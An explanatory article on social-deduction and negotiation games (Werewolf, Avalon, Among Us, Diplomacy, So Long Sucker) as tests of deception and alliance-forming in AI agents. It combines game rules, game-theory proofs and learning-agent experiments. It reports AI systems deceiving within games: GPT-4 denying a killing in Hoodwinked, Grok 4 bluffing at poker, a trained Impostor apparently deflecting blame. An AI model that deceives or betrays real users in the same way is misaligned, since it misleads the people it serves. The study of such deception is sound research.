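# Social-deduction and negotiation games as tests of deception and coalition formation in AI agents, and what is lost when agents cannot talk freely

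## Which games are used to study deception and alliances in AI agents?

In social-deduction and negotiation games, players win partly by hiding what they know, working out what others are hiding, or making deals that nobody enforces. Researchers use these games to test how AI agents mislead one another and how they form and break alliances. Work on one of them, the board game Diplomacy, goes back to the 1980s. In many newer tests, the players are large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Some tests let the agents converse freely, some limit them to a fixed list of messages, and others allow no messages at all.

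In an eight-player game of Werewolf, a moderator secretly assigns roles to two Werewolves, who know each other's identity, and six members of the village, who know only their own roles. One of the six is the Seer, who may learn one player's role each night, and another is the Doctor, who may protect one player each night. On the first night, the Werewolves, Ana and Dev, choose Carl as their victim, the Doctor protects someone else, and Ben, the Seer, inspects Ana. In the morning, the moderator announces that Carl is dead and was an ordinary villager. Ben says that he is the Seer and that Ana is a Werewolf. Ana replies that she is the real Seer and that Ben is a Werewolf. Dev backs her, two villagers believe her, and the players vote four to three to eliminate Ben. The moderator then reveals that Ben was the Seer. The village has lost its best source of information, but it now knows that Ana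 lied and will probably vote her out the next day.

Werewolf is a hidden-role, or social-deduction, game in which players belong to secret teams and an informed minority hides among an uninformed majority. *Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022) describes one team as having the advantage in numbers and the other the advantage in information. Ana's claim to be the Seer is a lie, and it deceives two villagers. Ana and Dev form a coalition, or alliance, which is a group of players who coordinate their actions for joint gain. The morning argument is free-form communication, since players use natural language and can say anything. The vote is structured communication, since a player can only submit a name.

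### The rules of the six games

Werewolf began as Mafia, a game Dmitry Davidoff created in 1986 while he was a psychology student in Moscow. Andrew Plotkin replaced the gangsters with werewolves in 1997. Nights and days alternate until the village has voted out every Werewolf or there are as many Werewolves as other players. The round above follows the rules in *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a technical report on a public platform where language models play one another. Under those rules, the Doctor may not protect herself or protect the same player two nights in a row, and a tied vote removes nobody. Other researchers use different rules. For example, *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) describes a version with seven players and an elected sheriff whose vote counts one and a half times.

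In The Resistance, players are secretly good or evil, and only the evil ones know who is who. A leader proposes a team for a mission, and everyone votes on it in public. If a majority agrees, the team members secretly choose to pass or fail the mission, and one fail is usually enough for it to fail. The good side wins if three of the five missions succeed, and the evil side wins if three fail. *AvalonBench* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023) tests language models on Avalon, a variant in which one good player, Merlin, also knows who the evil players are. If three missions succeed, the evil Assassin gets one guess at who Merlin is, and evil wins if the guess is right. This gives good players a reason to deceive too. Merlin has to guide his side without seeming to know too much, and ordinary good players often pretend to have secret knowledge so that the Assassin will pick them instead. Five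 to ten people can play, and the six-player version in *LLM-Based Agent Society Investigation* (2023) also has Percival, a good player who sees Merlin and the evil Morgana but cannot tell which is which.

Among Us is a video game with a structure similar to Werewolf's. Crewmates walk around a spaceship doing small tasks, while impostors, who look just like them, sabotage the ship and kill them. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the survivors discuss what happened and vote on whom to eject. The crew wins by finishing the tasks or ejecting the impostors, and the impostors win once they match the crew in number. The main difference from Werewolf is that players can see what others do. A crewmate may have watched the killing, or walked beside the accused the whole time.

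In Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe, with no secret roles and every unit visible to everyone. Each player tries to control a majority of the provinces called supply centers. A unit often needs support from another unit to overcome resistance, and that second unit may belong to another player. Players negotiate before each move, but their promises are not binding. They then write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. Each turn, a player has between 10^21 and 10^64 legal combinations of orders.

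*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) separates the versions of Diplomacy by what players may say to each other. In full-press Diplomacy, they talk in natural language, often privately. In restricted-press Diplomacy, they exchange messages in a fixed, machine-readable format, such as an offer of peace for the next turn. In no-press Diplomacy, they cannot send messages. Because the board and the legal moves are the same in every version, Diplomacy is unusually good for finding out what talk adds.

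Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players. The group tries to lay down cards in five colors, each color in order from one to five, for a perfect score of 25. Players hold their cards facing outward, so each sees everyone's hand except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of eight shared tokens on a hint. A hint can only point out all the cards of one color or one number in another player's hand. Discarding a card returns a token, and three wrong plays end the game. All players get the same score, so nobody gains by misleading anyone. Hanabi serves as a comparison case because conflicting interests cannot cause misunderstandings between its players.

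Mel Hausner, John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik invented So Long Sucker in 1950 as a game in which players need deals to make progress and must eventually break them to win. Sharan (2024), in *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'*, calls betrayal in the game inevitable. Each of four players starts with seven chips of their own color. On each turn, a player adds a chip to a pile or starts a new one, then chooses who goes next from the players whose color is not in that pile. If every color is there, the order of the chips decides who goes next. When a chip lands on another of the same color, the player of that color captures the pile, discards at least one chip and moves next. A player who must move but has no chips is out unless someone gives them one, and the last player left wins.

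In *So Long Sucker*, players may make any deal about the game, but only in front of everyone, and no rule enforces it. De Carufel and Jerade (2024) work through a case in which Yellow is running low on chips. Red asks Yellow to play a blue chip on an empty pile and pass the turn to Red. In return, Red promises to capture a different pile and give Yellow the yellow chip inside it. Red cannot capture that pile without Yellow's help, and Yellow needs the chip. But Yellow has to go first, and once Red has the pile, nothing forces Red to hand over the chip.

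| Game | What is hidden | Interests | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf / Mafia | Roles, teams and night actions | Opposed between teams, shared within them | Free-form by day, plus structured votes |
| The Resistance / Avalon | Roles, teams and who failed a mission | Opposed between teams, shared within them | Free-form and public, plus structured votes |
| Among Us | Who the impostors are, and whatever happens out of sight | Opposed between teams, shared within them | Free-form in meetings, plus structured votes |
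| Diplomacy | Intentions; the board is open | Mixed | None, structured or free-form, depending on the version |
| Hanabi | Each player's own cards | Fully shared | Structured hints |
| So Long Sucker | Intentions; all chips are visible | Mixed, with a single winner | Free-form and public |

The last column has three values: none, structured and free-form. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) uses the same values to sort its collection of 22 games. "None" is a little misleading, since the players can still watch each other. In no-press Diplomacy, for example, a player who supports a neighbor's attack makes a friendly gesture that the neighbor can see.

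### Deception, lies, bluffs and broken promises

Deception means causing another agent to hold a false belief for one's own gain, whether through words, actions or silence. In Avalon, for example, an evil player can deceive without speaking by secretly voting for the first mission to succeed, so that everyone on the team appears to be good.

A lie is a narrower kind of deception, a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes to mislead. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) gives an example from Hoodwinked, a text game in which one player secretly kills other players and the group then discusses who did it. OpenAI's GPT-4, playing the killer under the name Lena, denied killing Bryce even though another player told the group she had seen Lena do it.

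A bluff is an action that suggests a stronger or different hidden position than the player has. The standard example is raising in poker with bad cards. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had models play two-player poker without talking to each other. xAI's Grok 4 re-raised after an opponent's opening raise 56.7 percent of the time, including with some of its worst hands.

An agent breaks a commitment when it does not take an action it agreed to or announced. For example, two Diplomacy agents might agree not to enter each other's provinces, and then one of them moves in. That agent has broken its commitment whether it planned the attack all along, in which case its agreement was also a lie, or agreed in good faith and later found a better move.

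Betrayal means abandoning a coalition partner for one's own advantage while the partner still relies on the arrangement. If Red keeps the yellow chip and Yellow drops out because they don't have it, Red has betrayed Yellow. Red has also broken a commitment, but betrayal doesn't require one. Two Diplomacy players who have supported each other for several turns can betray each other even if they never agreed to anything.

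### Why researchers use games

It is hard to show that a model has deceived anyone in ordinary conversation, because someone must first establish what was true and what the model knew. The rules of a game determine much of this in advance. The Werewolf software of Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues permanently logs every message, vote and use of an ability, and records who could see each one. When a player claims to be the Seer on the second day, a researcher can look up that player's role and what the listeners knew when they believed the claim.

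The Werewolf agents in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* produce an even clearer record of what they claim. Each agent first picks a claim from a fixed grammar, such as a claim to a role, which may be false. The same model then puts the claim into ordinary words. The other players see only the words, but the record contains the original claim, so readers of the record don't have to interpret a vague sentence to find out what the agent asserted.

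Hidden-role games also test both deceiving and detecting deception. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) says Google DeepMind took up Werewolf partly because the same model has to deceive as a Werewolf and spot manipulation as a villager, with nothing at stake outside the game. Kelly adds that the two leading models, both from Google, could notice when a player's public claims did not match their votes.

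The record can show that a claim was false, but the claim may have been a mistake rather than a lie, since a language model can lose track of its own role or misremember who voted for whom. Lies are even harder to identify in Diplomacy because there are no hidden roles to check claims against. A researcher can identify a broken promise by comparing it with the orders that followed, but whether it was a lie depends on what the agent planned when it made the promise.

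### Agents that learn from reward and agents that already have language

Some of the agents in these studies learn by reinforcement learning. A neural network starts out acting almost at random and plays a huge number of games, while an algorithm adjusts it to make actions that led to reward more likely. Kopparapu and colleagues trained five agents this way, one Impostor and four Crewmates, for a billion time steps in a simple two-dimensional world partly based on Among Us. The Crewmates collect fuel for their ship and the Impostor freezes them. Each agent saw a small picture of its surroundings, two fuel gauges, and everyone's votes. Each member of the winning team got 4 points and each loser lost 4, with smaller rewards along the way, such as a quarter of a point for picking up fuel. The agents could not use words, and voting was their only explicit way to communicate. Sharan also used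 reinforcement learning to train agents that play So Long Sucker.

Other agents are language models prompted to play. They have learned from huge amounts of text but, in the basic setup, get no training on the game itself. A harness, the software around the model, supplies its prompts, memory, observations and permitted actions. At each decision, the harness of Light and colleagues gives the model the rules of Avalon, its role and what that role secretly knows, a summary of earlier rounds, the current discussion and a request to act. The model reasons in writing and states its choice in a sentence, which a second model converts into a format the game software can read. A Werewolf prompt in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gives the model's team (Villagers), its role (Doctor) and the limits on whom a Doctor may save. A model that lies as a Werewolf is playing the role its prompt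 assigned, so the lie is evidence that it can deceive, but much weaker evidence that it would do so unasked.

"Removing communication" therefore means different things for the two kinds of agent. Agents that learn from reward often have no communication to remove, because their designers never built a message channel and the agents developed their whole strategy without one. Researchers can add a channel later, as Kramár and colleagues did when they stopped training agents that had learned no-press Diplomacy and gave them a procedure for proposing contracts. For a language model, removing communication means leaving the discussion out of the harness. The model can still reason privately in words, and it keeps whatever it learned from its training text about how people play Werewolf.

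If silent agents that learned only from reward deceive each other, deception can arise without language. Deception by a silenced language model is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the model did not need to send messages to deceive. A fall in the model's win rate is also hard to interpret, since it might come from the missing information or from silent Werewolf being less like the games in its training text.

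An agent's results also depend on which other agents it plays with. In self-play, these are copies of itself or the partners it trained with, while in cross-play they are agents that trained separately. The five agents in Kopparapu and colleagues' study played only with one another, so each could adapt to the others' particular behavior. Only cross-play would show whether what they learned also works with unfamiliar agents.

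Researchers often compare agents over many games using the Elo rating, a score of relative strength from chess. If two players have ratings A and B, the first player's expected share of the points is 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)). Equal ratings mean even odds, and a lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss. Elo works less well when teams are unequal, because a player's results then depend on teammates and on who drew the easier role. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues instead used 31,472 games of Werewolf to estimate how much each model contributed in each role. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked near the middle overall but hurt its side when it played the Seer, which a single rating would not have shown.

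### Does deception need dialogue, and do the rules decide the result?

The first of two questions in this research is whether deception needs dialogue. Game theorists have long studied cheap talk, meaning messages that don't directly affect payoffs and bind nobody. The evil Avalon player who passes a mission and the poker player who raises on bad cards suggest that deception can happen without dialogue. But it is hard to see how Ana could have passed herself off as the Seer in silence, and Red and Yellow need some way to propose their deal. Silence may well prevent some kinds of deception and still allow others.

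The findings can also depend a lot on hand-written rules, such as who speaks when, what a message may contain and what happens after a tie. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues measured this effect in Werewolf by having Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview play all eight seats, with 500 games under each set of rules. Under the standard rules, the village won 73.4 percent of the time. Pilot games had already shown a strong village strategy in which the Seer announced herself at once and the Doctor protected her every night, and the Werewolves had no good answer. The researchers then barred the Doctor from protecting herself or the same player twice running, let tied votes remove nobody, and rotated who spoke and voted first. The village's share of wins fell to 56.7 percent with the same model still playing every role. The first figure therefore partly reflected the rules and is not, on its own, good evidence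 that Gemini is a poor liar.

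## Does game theory say that deception needs speech?

Game theorists study what players would do if everyone played as well as possible. Their main tool is the equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. If players deceive each other in an equilibrium of a game without messages, deception doesn't need speech.

### Bluffing in three-card poker

Harold Kuhn devised a version of poker small enough to solve by hand. Two players play without speaking, using only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and takes a card, and the third card stays face down. The first player may bet one more chip or check, which means passing. After a bet, the second player either calls by matching the chip or folds and gives up the pot. After a check, the second player may bet, in which case the first player calls or folds. If nobody folds,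 the higher card wins.

In one equilibrium, the first player always bets with the king, never bets with the queen, and bets with the jack one time in three. Suppose the second player holds the queen and sees a bet. The first player is equally likely to have been dealt the king or the jack but bets three times as often with the king, so one bet in four is a bluff. The pot now holds three chips, and calling costs one. Calling therefore wins three chips a quarter of the time and loses one chip the rest of the time, for an average of zero, the same as folding. If the first player bluffed more often, the second player would always call with the queen, and if less often, would always fold it.

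The second player calls with the queen one time in three, which makes the first player indifferent about bluffing too. A jack that checks always loses one chip. A jack that bets loses two chips to a king but breaks even against a queen, winning one chip two times in three and losing two chips otherwise. Kings and queens are equally likely, so betting also loses one chip on average. Bluffing with jacks helps the first player win more with kings. If the first player never bluffed, the second player would always fold a queen to a bet, and a king would win only one chip instead of sometimes winning two.

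The first player can avoid bluffing without lowering its expected payoff, because checking every hand is part of another equilibrium. But in every equilibrium, the second player bets with the jack one time in three after a check, so optimal play in this game involves deception even without speech.

Calling this deception needs a qualification, because equilibrium players mislead each other in particular hands but not on average. Before the bet, the player with the queen thinks there is a one-half probability that the opponent has the king. The bet raises that probability to three quarters. When the opponent has the jack, this moves the player's belief away from the truth. Over many hands, though, the belief is correct, since three in four bets come from a king. An agent that fools its opponents more often than they expect is exploiting a mistake in their expectations.

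### How much can free messages carry?

Unlike a bet, which puts a chip at risk, cheap talk has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a listener can learn from cheap talk. In their model, one player knows something and sends a message about it to a second player, who then takes an action that affects them both.

For example, suppose an engineer knows what a project will cost, and every figure from 0 to 100,000 dollars is equally likely. Her manager wants to grant exactly the cost, and she wants 10,000 dollars more than that. She can't credibly report the exact figure, because if her manager believed her, she would have a reason to add 10,000. But she can credibly say whether the cost is above or below 30,000. The manager then grants the middle of the range, 15,000 or 65,000. If the true cost is 20,000, she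 would like 30,000, which is closer to 15,000 than to 65,000, so she truthfully says the cost is below 30,000. If the cost is exactly 30,000, she would like 40,000, which is equally far from both grants, so the dividing line falls there.

Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium of their model, the informed player reports only which band the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found and repaired errors in the proof, and the theorem stands. If the engineer wanted only 5,000 dollars extra, she could credibly use three bands. If she wanted 25,000 or more, the manager couldn't learn anything from her. Crawford and Sobel also showed, under further assumptions, that the listener does better as the two players' preferences become more similar.

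The engineer never says anything false in these equilibria. As her interests move away from the manager's, her messages become vaguer until the manager ignores them. This is a reason to expect evasive answers from a well-matched pair, and successful lies mainly where a listener trusts too much.

Every cheap-talk game also has a babbling equilibrium, in which talk has no effect, according to the lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024). If the listener ignores every message, the speaker may as well send random ones, and if the messages are random, the listener is right to ignore them. *Going Public* (2026), which is about collective decisions, identifies babbling equilibria under both public and private messaging. According to the MIT slides, babbling equilibria are the only kind in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Anything the listener could use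 would hurt the speaker, so the speaker has no reason to reveal it.

Werewolf is zero-sum between the teams, so a villager would learn nothing from what a known Werewolf says. Talk still matters because most of the people a villager hears from are on the same team, but the villager doesn't know which ones. In Diplomacy, the players' interests partly overlap, so even a non-binding contract can be informative.

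### One detective in a game of five

A small game of Mafia shows who gains from talking. There are five players, one of them a mafioso, and nobody has a special role. If the town votes someone out at random, it hits the mafioso on the first day one time in five. If it misses, the mafioso kills another player that night, and the town has one chance in three the next day. A second miss leaves one town member facing the mafioso, who wins. The town's chance is

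1/5 + (4/5)(1/3) = 7/15, or about 47 percent.

Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) proved in *Mafia* that when the town has no detective, discussion can't improve on eliminating players at random. The mafioso can deceive the town by following whatever strategy it adopts, which makes him look exactly like everyone else. The players need messages only to agree on a random victim. In the paper's method, everyone announces a number at the same moment, and the sum determines who is eliminated. If they announced in turn, a mafioso speaking last could choose a number that made the sum select someone else.

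Now suppose one member of the town is a detective, who learns whether one player is the mafioso before the first day, and nobody dies that night. She picks the mafioso one time in four. If she finds him, she says so and the town votes him out. If she doesn't, she keeps quiet and the town votes at random as before. The town now wins with probability at least

1/4 + (3/4)(7/15) = 3/5.

The mafioso loses if he claims to be the detective and accuses someone else, as long as the real detective always responds by claiming the role himself. The other three players then know that one of the two claimants is the mafioso, and the town votes out either one. If it picks the mafioso, it wins immediately. If it picks the detective, four players remain, the mafioso kills one of the other three overnight, and the two surviving town members vote him out the next day. The result is the same whoever claims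 the role first. The mafioso therefore does best to stay quiet.

*How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)* (Brand, 2026) proves that a false claim loses in a close variant of this game with five or more players. With three or four players, the town gets only one vote, so it has an even chance of choosing correctly between two claimants. The proof also covers only a single mafioso. With two, one can pose as the detective while the other poses as an ordinary player, as Ana and Dev did in the earlier Werewolf game.

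The detective can help the town even more by also announcing her result when she checked an innocent player. The mafioso still can't counterclaim, so everyone believes her, and only three suspects remain. The town then has a one in three chance of picking the mafioso. If it misses, his best move is to kill the detective, which leaves him, the cleared player and one other suspect, and the cleared player has to guess between the other two. The town wins 1/3 + (2/3)(1/2) = 2/3 of the games in which she checks an innocent player. Including the 1/4 of games in which she finds the mafioso, it wins 1/4 + (3/4)(2/3) = 3/4 overall.

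None of this requires free-form language. In the first version, each player needs only five possible messages, one for "nothing to report" and one to accuse each of the four others. Players could send these messages through a trial vote before the real one. Players with nothing to report would vote for themselves, and a vote for anyone else would mean "I am the detective, and this is the mafioso." The learning agents in *Hidden Agenda*, who could communicate explicitly only by voting, had a channel of roughly this kind. Silence hurts the town and helps the mafioso here, because without the channel the detective keeps her information but can use it only through her own vote, which is one of five.

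Structured messages can do even better than open speech, as Brand shows. In his version of the game, the detective makes her first check only after the first night, yet the town wins five games in six. The players write coded messages and use cryptography to shuffle them, so that nobody can tell who sent which. The detective's message contains a list of the other players in random order, divided into pieces that no player can read alone. The town votes its way down the list from the top while the detective checks players from the bottom. This way, the town never wastes a vote on the detective or on someone she has cleared, and the mafioso never learns whom to kill. He wins only if he survives the first vote, happens to kill the detective that night, and then survives a vote among three players:

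(3/4)(1/3)(2/3) = 1/6.

### How many mafiosi balance a large game?

Braverman and colleagues found that in a very large town without a detective, the mafia has an even chance of winning when its size is on the order of the square root of the number of players. In their simulations, the figure was about 0.643 times the square root, so around 64 mafiosi have an even chance against the other 9,936 players in a town of 10,000.

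Such a small group can compete because the town votes at random and the mafia never kills its own members. Each full round removes two players, but it removes a mafioso only when the vote hits one. When three quarters of the players are gone, the mafia has lost only about half its members, so its share of the survivors has doubled. It wins if it reaches a majority before the votes eliminate all its members.

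If the town has even one detective, the mafia needs a fixed fraction of the players to keep a comparable chance of winning. When the town grows a hundredfold, the mafia must also grow a hundredfold, whereas without a detective it would only need to grow tenfold. The detective helps the town mostly by identifying innocent people. She would probably die before finding more than about half the mafiosi, and the remaining half would still be too many for a town voting at random. So in Braverman and colleagues' strategy, she checks players at random for a while and then sends an encrypted list of the innocent ones to everyone on it. She asks the town to vote her out, which reveals her identity and proves that the list is genuine. The people on the list can then coordinate their votes in secret, much as the mafia does at night.

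A mafioso could pose as the detective and send a false list. To prevent this, the town votes out everyone who claims the role, in the order they claimed it. The mafia would lose a member by lying, while an honest detective is no worse off because she was going to die anyway.

Braverman and colleagues also give a strategy that needs no cryptography. The detective waits until she has cleared more than half of the surviving players, publishes their names, and has the town vote her out. The listed players are a majority and can remove everyone else. This gives the town some chance against a mafia that is a small fraction of the players, but even a much smaller mafia can still win by killing the detective early. Braverman and colleagues left open whether any strategy with only public messages can do as well as the encrypted one.

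The balance also depends on the schedule. Braverman and colleagues conjectured that with two nights for every day, a mafia on the order of the cube root of the population would be enough. In *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games*, Yao (2008) proved one of their conjectures, which extends the analysis beyond the ordinary schedule.

### Public and private messages in hidden-role games

*Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines an equilibrium for the whole family of hidden-role games. The uninformed majority first chooses a joint strategy, including how many messages its members send and what those messages mean. The informed minority knows this strategy and responds as well as it can. The value of the game is what the majority can expect to get under these conditions. If the minority had to commit first, the majority could agree on a long password that the minority didn't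 know, which would reveal everyone's team at once.

The definition has three versions, which allow no messages, only public messages that everyone hears, or both public messages and private ones between pairs of players. Carminati and colleagues compare them in a version of matching pennies. One of several players is secretly an adversary, and everyone chooses heads or tails at the same time. The others win only if all the choices match, including the adversary's. With five players and no messages, they win one game in 16. Public messages don't help, because the adversary hears the plan and does the opposite. Adding private messages raises their chance to one in six.

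Suppose a trusted mediator privately tells each of the five players what to choose. The mediator picks at random from twelve plans: all heads, all tails, and the ten in which exactly one player differs from the rest. An adversary who is told "heads" faces six equally likely possibilities. In four of them, one of the other players has been told tails, so the team has already failed. In the other two, everyone else has heads or everyone else has tails. The adversary can't tell which, and spoils only one of them. The team accepts failure in most cases so that the adversary can't tell what the others will choose. As long as a majority of the players are honest, they can use cryptography to replace the mediator without trusting any single person.

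Seemingly minor rules can matter as much as the channel. If the five players choose one after another without seeing each other's choices, public messages start to help. The team waits for the first player to choose, then the second announces heads or tails for everyone else to follow. If the first player is the adversary, their choice is already fixed and matches the announcement half the time, so the team wins at least one game in ten. In another of Carminati and colleagues' examples, two good players and one evil player elect a winner, and good can win at most two thirds of the time. But if the two good role cards carry different labels, good can always win. Everyone reads out a label, the evil player has to copy one of the two real ones, and whoever has the label nobody else claimed must be good. In real Avalon decks, the ordinary good cards often differ, but by convention players ignore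 this.

Carminati and colleagues also measure how much the majority loses because roles are secret. Their "price of hidden roles" is the value of the game with public teams divided by its value with secret teams. In the worst case, this ratio equals one divided by the probability of the most likely team assignment. With five players and two evil ones chosen at random, there are ten equally likely assignments, so the ratio can be as high as ten. A game reaches this limit if all the good players have to name the correct teams at the very start, since they can only guess. In plain Resistance, the ratio is only about 3.3, because the good team would always win with public teams and wins 30 percent of the time with secret ones.

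How hard these values are to calculate depends on the communication allowed. Carminati and colleagues give a method whose running time grows at a manageable rate with the size of the game, provided that the number of players is fixed, players can send private messages, and the minority coordinates perfectly. With only public messages, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no fast general method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. If the minority can't coordinate perfectly, the problem is hard even with private messages.

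Their method solved several small versions of Avalon exactly. The table shows the good side's chance of winning when players can send private messages and play optimally. Mordred is an evil player whom Merlin can't see.

| Special roles | Five players | Six players |
|---|---|---|
| None (The Resistance) | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| Merlin | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Merlin and Mordred | 41.0% | 52.5% |
| Merlin and two Mordreds | 27.8% | 29.1% |
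| Merlin, Mordred, Percival and Morgana | 55.8% | Too large to solve |

With Merlin as the only special role, good completes three missions in every game. Evil can then win only by guessing who Merlin is, and with five players it succeeds one time in three, no better than a blind guess among the three good players. Merlin therefore guides every mission without giving the Assassin any clue to his identity. Even when Merlin knows nothing, having one unique good role helps the good players coordinate, much as the labels did. With two Mordreds, Merlin sees nobody, but good still wins 27.8 percent of the time. Without the coordination benefit, it would win only 20 percent, its 30 percent win rate without Merlin times the two in three chance that he escapes the Assassin.

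Because the good side could always ignore its private channels, it could not guarantee itself more than these values by talking in the open. The values are a poor guide to what an effective conversation would sound like. Carminati and colleagues expect optimal players to exchange messages closer to cryptographic codes than to natural language, and they suspect that people would find most of the strategies incomprehensible.

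### What the theory leaves out about learners and language

These results assume that players know what to expect from each other. In Kuhn poker, the second player knows exactly how often a bet is a bluff, and in Carminati and colleagues' games the evil team knows the good team's whole strategy. Agents that learn by playing have to discover what others will do, and they may settle on a strategy that works only against their training partners, such as bluffing far too often because those partners never call. A group may also get stuck babbling, or sending meaningless messages, when talk would help everyone. Early in training, messages are close to random, so listeners learn to ignore them, and then senders have no reason to make them meaningful. If agents trained with a message channel do no better than agents without one, this may be why.

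In game theory, a message is also an arbitrary label whose meaning comes from a convention the players already share. The detective's vote in the trial round works only if everyone knows what it means. Players who share a natural language can explain a convention during the game, even to someone who hasn't thought of it. They can also explain why the town should vote out both claimants, or ask a claimant an awkward question. Equilibrium analysis assumes that everyone has already worked all of this out.

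The theory leaves out persuasion for the same reason. A perfect player can't be flustered, flattered or talked out of a correct calculation, but people can, and perhaps language models can too. Brand remarks that AI systems play Mafia much as people do, trying to trip up the other team through psychology. These systems usually talk in front of everyone, without the private channels that Carminati and colleagues' method needs. For games with only public messages, Carminati and colleagues don't know whether the value can always be computed in a finite amount of time, so nobody can yet say in general how far a language model's play in an ordinary discussion is from the best possible.

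## Do learning agents deceive or team up when they have no language?

Kuhn poker shows that perfect players would bluff without speaking, but learning agents start with no idea what a bluff is or what the other players will do. Several research teams have trained agents in games with hidden roles or interests, giving them either no words or only symbols with no meaning. The agents learned to identify hidden enemies and to win while hiding their own roles. It is harder to establish whether they deceived each other, because that depends on what the other agents believed.

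### Freezing, fuel and votes

Hidden Agenda, the game that Kopparapu and colleagues built, puts four Crewmates and one Impostor on a map of 40 by 31 squares. Fuel cells lie in rooms near the corners. A player can carry two at a time to a grate in the center, and the Crewmates win when they have delivered enough. The Impostor has a freezing beam that reaches two squares ahead and one to each side. A frozen Crewmate can't act for the rest of the game, and the Impostor wins when only one Crewmate is still active. If nobody has won after 3,000 steps, the game is a draw.

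A vote begins when a Crewmate outside the beam's reach sees the Impostor fire it, or when 200 steps have passed since the last vote. Voting lasts 25 steps. Each player votes for someone or abstains, and can change that choice at every step after seeing how the others voted on the previous one. Only the final votes count. A player who receives at least half of them goes to jail, and the Crewmates win if that player is the Impostor.

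Only the last vote counts, so the 24 before it are non-binding signals, or "cheap talk" in game theory. Each vote has six options, so a player can send more than four billion billion different sequences. Hidden Agenda therefore tests agents that have no language but can still communicate.

Kopparapu and colleagues ran the billion-step training ten times. The Crewmates won mainly by voting out the Impostor in three runs and mainly by delivering fuel in two. In the other five, the Impostor won by freezing the Crewmates. Once one side was winning quickly, the other got too little useful feedback to learn a counter-strategy. Kopparapu and colleagues call the three outcomes equilibria, but not in the game-theoretic sense. Learning settled there, but a losing agent might still have done better by changing its strategy.

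Some of the learned behavior looks like teamwork. In the runs that the Crewmates won by delivering fuel, they tended to move in two pairs, and the members of a pair usually cast the same final vote. Human Among Us players use a similar buddy system, because an impostor who attacks one partner leaves the other as a witness.

### How much did the training supply?

Training used information that players don't have during a game. Each agent has one part that chooses actions and another, called the critic, that helps improve those choices by estimating how well things are going. During training, the critic received every player's true role and distance. The agent also had to predict everyone's role from its memory of the game, and the training algorithm corrected its predictions using the true roles. Agents had none of this information when they chose their actions.

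When Kopparapu and colleagues trained a standard agent without these two additions, the Impostor came to dominate by freezing Crewmates in all ten runs. If the additions made no difference, a gap at least as large as ten runs against five would arise by chance about three times in a hundred, so they probably mattered. Because the standard agent lacked both, the comparison doesn't show which one helped. The result suggests that Crewmates had trouble learning to spot a hidden enemy from wins and losses alone.

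Other behavior came partly from the reward scheme. Crewmates earned as much for delivering a fuel cell as for picking it up. The Impostor earned a point for each Crewmate it froze, and the victim lost one. The researchers also varied the amount of fuel, the time between votes, the beam's recharge time and the extra rewards, running each combination once. They wanted the settings that produced the most diverse strategies, so the variety of outcomes is partly a result of that selection.

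No reward encouraged Crewmates to stay together, so the pairing is more likely to be something the agents worked out themselves. But the evidence comes from ten simulated games with agents from only one of the three outcomes. The researchers also sorted the Crewmates so that the closest two came first, and some pair will always be the closest. The sorting doesn't explain why the pairs voted alike. A simpler explanation than a coalition is that two Crewmates standing side by side see the same events, so they would often vote for the same player even if they ignored each other. To test whether they had formed a coalition, researchers could change one partner's early votes and see whether the other's vote changed too.

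### Did the Impostor mislead anyone?

Kopparapu and colleagues describe one game and interpret it after the fact. The Impostor stayed close to the pink Crewmate, tried to freeze it and missed. In the next vote, most votes went to one or the other of these two, apparently because the other players couldn't tell which had fired. They jailed the pink Crewmate. The Impostor then tried to freeze the green Crewmate and missed again, and green voted against it at almost every step of the following vote. The Impostor first voted for green, then switched to blue, who was wasting a vote on the jailed player. The purple Crewmate then joined green, and their two votes out of four were enough to win.

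The Impostor benefited from the first vote, and its switch to blue looks like an attempt to blame a player who was already behaving oddly. But it may have followed the pink Crewmate only to freeze it, and the confusion may have been luck. In some runs, the Impostor also learned to freeze only Crewmates who were alone. This is good concealment, but it has a simple cause, since the rules start a vote immediately when the Impostor fires in front of a witness. Freezing lone Crewmates also keeps the others ignorant without necessarily making them believe anything false.

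Kopparapu and colleagues didn't measure deception, but their agents' role predictions could be used to compare how strongly the Crewmates suspect the Impostor before and after it acts, for example by voting for blue. The paper reports only the average error of the predictions over training. In the runs that Crewmates came to win, the error fell early, but by the end it was similar in all three outcomes. Kopparapu and colleagues presume this is because the Impostor had improved. It could have done so by learning to look innocent, or just by winning before the Crewmates had seen much.

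### A silent Avalon player with explicit beliefs

*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepRole, an agent whose beliefs are much easier to inspect. It plays five-player Avalon with three good players, including Merlin, and two evil players, including the Assassin. There are 60 ways to deal these roles, and DeepRole keeps a probability for each.

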